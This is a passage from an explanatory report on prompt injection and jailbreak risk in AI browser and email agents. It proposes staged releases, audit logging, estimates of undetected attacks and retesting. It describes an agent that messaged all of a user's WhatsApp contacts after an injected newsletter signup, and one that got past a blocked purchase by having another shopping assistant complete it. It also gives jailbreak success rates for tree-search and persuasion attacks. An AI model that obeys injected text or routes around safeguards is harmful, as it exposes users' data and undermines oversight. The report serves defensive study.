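The update did not stop all attacks on Atlas. Zenity reported more in January 2026 and presented them that August. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes one in which a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and it messaged all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing an Amazon purchase, but the agent had Amazon's own shopping assistant complete it. Limiting one agent's actions may therefore fail if that agent can ask another to act. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier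 in the year.

Zenity nevertheless considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested, which also included Claude in Chrome. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* reports that one attack worked on all six products tested by another company, LayerX, and that only OpenAI fixed it. Starting with 1,000 users does not seem to have given Anthropic's extension better defences than Atlas, which launched worldwide. The smaller release did limit how many people could have been harmed in the first months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures showing which release led to more real incidents. Zenity and LayerX both sell security products, and CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* notes that Zenity had announced $125 million in new funding that week.

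OpenAI closed its Atlas browser on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing functions into ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) presents this as a product reshuffle, so the closure is not evidence that Atlas was too dangerous to keep.

### Launching when some attacks succeed

The developer of every release described here knew that some attacks would work. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called the pilot's 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and said he had trouble imagining how releasing such a product without complete protection could be a good idea. He praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but doubted that ordinary users could judge them.

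Three more points support his view. First, less skilled testers will measure a lower rate of successful attacks. Anthropic extended the beta in November 2025 with a measured rate of 1.4%, which it said still represented "meaningful risk", and the stronger test later gave 16.7% for the same model with the probes from that period. Second, attackers choose which attacks to send, so a success that was rare in testing can become the usual case in practice. Third, the harm can reach people who never agreed to take part. The WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's demonstration had not installed Atlas, and a supplier whose confidential emails leak from a customer's mailbox didn't choose the assistant either.

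Defenders of launching can reply that people are vulnerable too. Companies give employees email even though some fall for fraudulent messages, because the benefit is large and other controls limit the damage. OpenAI makes a similar comparison when it says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. On this view, a company should compare the assistant with what people would otherwise do, and requiring that no attack ever succeed amounts to banning every agent that reads text from strangers. Anthropic said in 2025 that such agents were already appearing, which made the safety work urgent. Their arrival is a good argument for research and a small pilot, but a weaker one for general release, because a competitor's risky product doesn't make a company's own safer.

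In July 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic said of auto mode that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Even if she is right about known attacks, the history of the retired test is a reason to be cautious about unknown ones.

The comparison with people holds only if each success does similar damage. A fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next, but a text that fools one copy of the assistant may fool thousands of others the same morning. The email company therefore accepts a non-zero rate of misleading summaries in its launch requirements but relies on fixed limits to prevent leaks.

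Willison was less absolute about Atlas than about Anthropic's pilot. When Atlas launched, he wrote that he wouldn't trust any of these browser agents until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". A company can make such testing a condition of a staged release.

### What the law requires

Neither EU nor US law sets a maximum attack success rate for a product like the email assistant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to run adversarial tests and document the results. This duty normally falls on the model's supplier, not on a company that builds an email product with it. The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to resist manipulation by outsiders, but the EU is still phasing in those rules and they would not normally cover an email assistant.

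EU data protection law is more directly relevant, because mailboxes are full of personal data. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires security measures that suit the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. It doesn't require the tests to be attacks. The United States has no general federal law that requires adversarial testing of AI products, though contracts and rules for particular industries may.

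### A release rule for the email assistant

The company should write its release rule before the first customer joins, because stopping looks much more expensive once sales depend on the next step. In this invented version, a known contact is someone the user has written to before, and ordinary code enforces the known-contact limit.

| Step | Reach | What the assistant may do | Condition for the next step |
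|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, two weeks | 1,000 people | Summarise, draft, and send to known contacts after confirmation | The repaired version has met every launch requirement in the test plan |
| Invited testers, first month | 2,000 people | Summarise and draft only | Engineers have explained every reported case in which an email changed what the assistant did |
| Invited testers, second month | The same 2,000 | Also send to known contacts after confirmation | In a drill, staff have switched off each function within 15 minutes |
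| Opt-in preview, three months | 10,000 people | The same | Rewards have been on offer throughout, and outside experts with 20 new days find no repeatable way to leak mail |
| General release, two weeks at each size | 20,000, then 60,000, then 200,000 people | The same | The higher forecast is still acceptable for the next size |

Each of these conditions requires somebody to do something that could fail. A lack of incidents isn't enough to meet any of them, because it might only mean that nobody has attacked the feature.

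Once customers are involved, each step gives the assistant either more users or more powers, but not both. If attacks rose after a step that changed both, the company couldn't tell which change caused the rise. Any new power, such as writing to strangers or sending without confirmation, goes to the employees first. Having fewer users also limits how much harm one attack can do. If a text that worked 17.6% of the time reached every user, it would succeed against about 1,760 people in the preview, compared with 35,200 at full size.

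Business customers need their own limits. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the Chrome extension is off by default for large organisations, whose administrators can turn it on and restrict it to approved sites. The email company could similarly let an administrator turn off sending or exclude the finance department. As the Cloud Security Alliance argues, patches fix individual faults, while a narrower scope limits the damage from the next one.

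The security engineer on duty can stop the rollout alone, at any hour, without asking the product team. Restarting it takes two people, the head of security and a senior manager whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Some events stop the relevant function without anyone's judgement:

- One confirmed leak of private mail turns off sending for everyone.
- If more than 20 users' assistants try to write to the same outside address in a day, the code holds those emails until someone has looked. This will sometimes delay replies to a conference organiser, and an attacker can get round it by using many addresses, but it limits the simplest kind of mass attack.
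- If a known test attack gets past a fixed rule, the assistant stops reading mail from outside the company that uses it.

The assistant runs on the company's servers, so a switch there can turn off a function for every user at once. Fixing a fault in a browser extension may instead require a new version on each user's computer. The company should have a separate switch for each function, so that a problem with sending doesn't leave everyone without summaries. For a security fault, switching off the function is usually better than returning to the previous version, which may have weaknesses that the current one fixed.

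Switching the feature off quickly doesn't recall emails it has already sent. Suppose an attack on 10,000 users succeeds against 400 of them, spread evenly over an eight-hour day, or 50 mailboxes an hour. If the company notices after four hours and takes another 15 minutes to stop sending, the attack will have compromised about 212 mailboxes. Halving the time needed to notice would save 100 of them, compared with about six for halving the time needed to stop sending.

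## Counting real attacks and retesting after launch

Once the email assistant is on sale, the company can start to replace its assumed 100 attacks a month with a count of real ones. The filter's records will undercount them, because they include only the attacks it recognises. Users won't report all the attacks it misses, because a successful attack may leave nothing odd in the reply they see. Dziemian and colleagues required successful attacks in their contest to be hidden in this way.

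### What to record

Microsoft's audit log for Copilot and other AI applications is a useful example. According to Microsoft, an entry can list the files and emails that Copilot used, whether it read or changed them, any policy that blocked it, and the version of the model. One field shows whether the system detected a prompt injection in a file, and another shows whether it detected a jailbreak in the user's message. A "false" in either field can mean that the text was harmless or that the detector missed an attack, so anyone looking for missed attacks has to use the other fields.

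The email company should record enough to reconstruct a session months later.

| Record | Details | What it can reveal later |
|---|---|---|
| Content read | Every email the assistant opened, including hidden text and anything the filter removed | Attacks that only a newer filter recognises |
| Actions proposed | Each tool call as the model wrote it, before any check | What the model tried to do, even if a later layer stopped it |
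| Actions blocked | The layer and rule responsible, and the filter's score | Attackers practising |
| Approvals | What the screen displayed, the user's answer and how long it took | Whether the user chose the action or waved it through |
| Final answer | The summary or reply as the user saw it | False summaries, which involve no suspicious tool call |
| Versions | Model, system prompt, tools, permissions and filter | Which users had the vulnerable version |

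Keeping copies of customers' mail is risky because the copies are worth stealing. A digital fingerprint of each email is safer to store, but the company can use it to find only exact copies of a known attack. The company could keep full copies for a limited time and fingerprints for longer. If it deleted the full copies after 180 days, it could not search them for a reworded version of an attack that became known on day 200.

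The log also needs testing. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without recording this in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user only had to ask Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. Korman noticed the gap by accident while testing his company's software, so innocent users had probably caused it too. The email company can reduce this risk by having the search tool record every email it fetches, whatever the model puts in its answer. It can also compare the log with the mail server's list of fetched messages.

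### Estimating the attacks nobody saw

The company can use two imperfect detection methods to estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose it runs a newer filter over last month's stored mail and finds 40 attacks. Separately, it searches the proposed actions for signs of hijacking, such as a recipient the user never mentioned, and finds 30. People confirm every case, and 12 attacks appear on both lists.

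The second method found 12 of the first method's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all attacks, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the two methods found 58 different attacks (40 + 30 − 12), so both missed an estimated 42. Biologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions its use for estimating the number of faults in software.

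With counts this small, the estimate is rough. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a small-sample version of the formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. Here it gives 97, with the usual 95% range running from about 65 to 129.

The company also has to decide what counts as one attack. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the technique to two lists of fraudulent websites over 80 days, after grouping the sites into scams that behaved alike. It estimated that the lists together covered about 40% of the scams but 80% of the network address blocks involved. The email company should likewise group copies of the same text into one campaign, because otherwise a single text sent to 1,000 users could dominate the estimate.

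The estimate is too low if the two methods tend to catch the same attacks. If there were really 150 attacks, independent methods that found 40 and 30 of them would have about eight in common. If both methods respond to the same crude wording, they might have 12 in common, and the formula would give 100. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this overlap.

| Found by both | Estimated total | Found by at least one | Estimated unseen |
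|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 8 | 150 | 62 | 88 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

In the worst case, some attacks are invisible to both methods. The company could have received 200 well-disguised attacks on top of the 100, and the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12.

The estimate can also be far too high. If the filter removes emails before users see any result, users can't report them, so the filter's list and the users' reports hardly overlap. The second method therefore has to examine everything the first one examined, including blocked mail.

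Analysts can't tell from the two lists alone whether the methods behind them are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. It also describes a likely cause of overlap in hospitals, where the doctors who code a diagnosis often also report it elsewhere. A security team would create the same problem if its analysts looked for hijacked actions mainly in sessions the filter had already flagged.

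*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes how to ensure independence by making the second method a random sample of the whole population. At one attack in 100,000 sessions, that would take far too much reading, so the company could sample from a riskier group. Suppose that in 20,000 sessions a month, the assistant proposes writing to an address that appears only in an email it has read. If reviewers check 2,000 of these sessions at random, with the users' permission, and find four attacks, the group probably contains about 40, though anything from 11 to 100 would be plausible. The sample would provide no information about false summaries.

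### Bounties, researchers, planted attacks and incident reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults, so it over-represents the faults that earn a reward. Anthropic offered its reward for a universal jailbreak in a private test of its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues (2025) received 113 jailbreak reports through HackerOne, which runs bounties, and marked 17 as not applicable. None of the other 96 was a universal jailbreak. Because the test used a prototype, it doesn't show how quickly a company repairs a released product after a bounty report.

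Independent researchers choose their own targets and tend to prefer well-known products and flaws that make a striking demonstration. Korman reported the Copilot flaw on 4 July 2025 and saw the behaviour change by 10 July. Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August, 44 days after his report. But Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same flaw about a year earlier. Companies should measure repair times from the first report, even if they dismissed it. EchoLeak, the other Copilot flaw described earlier, took about four months to fix.

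Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that the company had informed neither those affected nor the public. Incident databases depend on publicity, so they over-represent cases that somebody chose to publish. The OECD's entry for the audit flaw, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), dates from 20 August, three days after the planned fix. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6238* (2025) reproduces Korman's article. If he had kept quiet, both databases might have lacked the case, so their agreement does not suggest that they are nearly complete. They are useful for finding new kinds of attack to add to the threat model, but a poor basis for a monthly count of attacks.

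Planted attacks are test attacks the company sends to its own accounts on the live service. They over-represent techniques the company already knows, but the company knows how many it sent. If it plants 200 and its two detection methods together find 120, the methods catch 60%. At that rate, the 58 real attacks they found suggest a total of about 97 real attacks. Real attackers probably disguise their emails better than the testers do, which would make the true total higher. Apollo Research's exercise with Claude Code in 2026 reduced this problem by having outsiders create the attacks. No outsider has to report a planted attack, so the company can also measure how long its staff take to notice it and switch off the affected function.

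### Why old results expire

A test result applies to one version of a product, and a small update can change the result a great deal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.1, a minor update of Fable 5. The study tested jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored model wrote the attacks without human help, using two methods against all three targets. Tree search is an adaptive method that, like Nasr and colleagues' automated search, keeps improving the most promising attempts, here for up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model reworded the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and got no feedback. Five models from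 different developers judged the apparent successes, and a success counted only if at least four agreed.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success of one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of tree search when the model responded | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
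| Success of persuasion when the model responded | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Half the attempts behind the study's headline pooled figures were one-shot persuasion, so the figures are not purely adaptive success rates. Persuasion's success rate rose eighteenfold between the two Fable versions, which accounts for most of the change in the pooled figures.

Franco distinguishes between refusing more and resisting better. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, and an empty response can't be harmful. When it did respond, tree search succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8, so its advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came mostly from responding less. Under persuasion, Fable 5 did much better than the other two even when it responded, so it was more resistant to that attack.

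The unconditional rates matter more to a company estimating harm, because a blocked attack does no damage. The difference matters when a supplier makes a model less reluctant to respond, since successful attacks may then rise even if the model resists as well as before. Franco's requests were all harmful, so the company would have to measure separately how many harmless requests each model refuses.

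The size of the change between the Fable versions is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues persuasively that a stronger attacker could not have made the target safer, yet tree search succeeded less often on child-safety requests (5.49%, down from 10.17%). Franco's other argument, that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally across methods, is weaker because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes its only attempt. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the change came from the attacker, but Franco has not done so.

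The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the judges' voting rule. If one or two votes out of five had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have looked the weakest. Fable 5 did best under every rule. The study had no large-scale human check of its results and left out the filters and system prompts of real products, so its rates can't serve as a forecast for the email assistant.

Success rates varied widely by subject, which the averages did not show. Attacks about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, while Fable 5 was the weakest of the three models on misinformation. Tests with fixed disguises, such as encoded text, would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses. Attacks using those disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5, in about 47,000 attempts on each. Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1.

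### What to retest after a change

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. It also tells companies to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and to keep a log of changes to system prompts. The code is voluntary, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says that a European standard, EN 304 223, builds on it. ETSI (2026), a standards body, announced the standard in January.

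The code doesn't define a major update, and Franco's results suggest that a version number is a poor guide. The email company could use this rule, which depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| Model, including point releases and changes to its reasoning settings | Harmless requests, fixed attack set, new automated search and expert attacks |
| System prompt | Harmless requests and fixed attack set, plus a new search if the change affects how the assistant treats email |
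| New tool, or a new function in an old one | Threat model, every fixed rule, harmless requests, fixed attack set, and expert attacks on the new function |
| Looser permissions | Every fixed rule, the attacks that the old limit stopped, and both forecasts |
| Tighter permissions | The changed rule and harmless requests |
| Filter or its threshold | Secret trigger, miss rate, false alarm rate, forced failures, and a new search against the whole assistant |
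| No change for three months | Fixed attack set and a new search, because attackers have had time to learn |

The assistant must still meet its original launch requirements after each change. During an attack, the company may switch off a function or tighten a permission before testing the change, as long as it tests within a day. It must test before loosening any restriction.

Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the company should ask for a version that will not change. It can also run part of the fixed attack set every week to catch unannounced changes.

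Small differences between versions may be due to chance. To help check, the company can run the same 500 scenarios on both versions and look at the ones whose outcome changed. Suppose 15 attacks that failed against the old version succeed against the new one, and five do the reverse. If the versions were equally secure, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the company should investigate before releasing the new version.

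### Adding real attacks to the tests

When a new attack succeeds against a current Claude model, Anthropic adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. This is a sensible way to fix known weaknesses, but the company then needs to test with other attacks.

Setting aside a random half of the collected attacks for testing isn't enough. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 105,000 harmful and harmless texts from 18 collections and trained classifiers to tell them apart. On new texts from familiar collections, one classifier scored a random attack above a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. On collections it had never seen, it did so 91.2% of the time, which means it ranked pairs wrongly about 22 times as often. Fomin found that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the collections. Many collections contained only attacks or only harmless texts,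 so recognising the collection was often enough to give the right answer.

The email company could easily make the same mistake. If its harmless examples came from the employees' pilot and its attacks from customers' mail, a filter could score well just by recognising whose mail it was. The company should take both kinds of example from the same mailboxes, and withhold whole attack campaigns, rather than random emails, from the engineers. Fomin's test didn't include attackers who adapt, so even the lower figure may overstate how well the filter would do in practice.

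Real attacks also come mostly from the company's own detection methods, so a test set made only of them would favour the defences that caught them. The company should therefore report three success rates separately:

- For real attacks, it uses a few examples from each campaign, with private details removed, so that a spammer who sent 1,000 copies doesn't dominate the result.
- For the threat model, it keeps the same number of scenarios in each row, even for rows where it has never seen a real attack.
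- For new attacks, it writes a fresh set against each major version, using more than one search method. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared two ways of scoring attempts in a tree search and found that, on all four models tested, each version of the search found some jailbreaks that the other missed.

If no attack in one of these groups succeeds for two releases in a row, the company commissions harder attacks, as Anthropic did when it retired its first browser test. It also keeps the old attacks to catch weaknesses that return.
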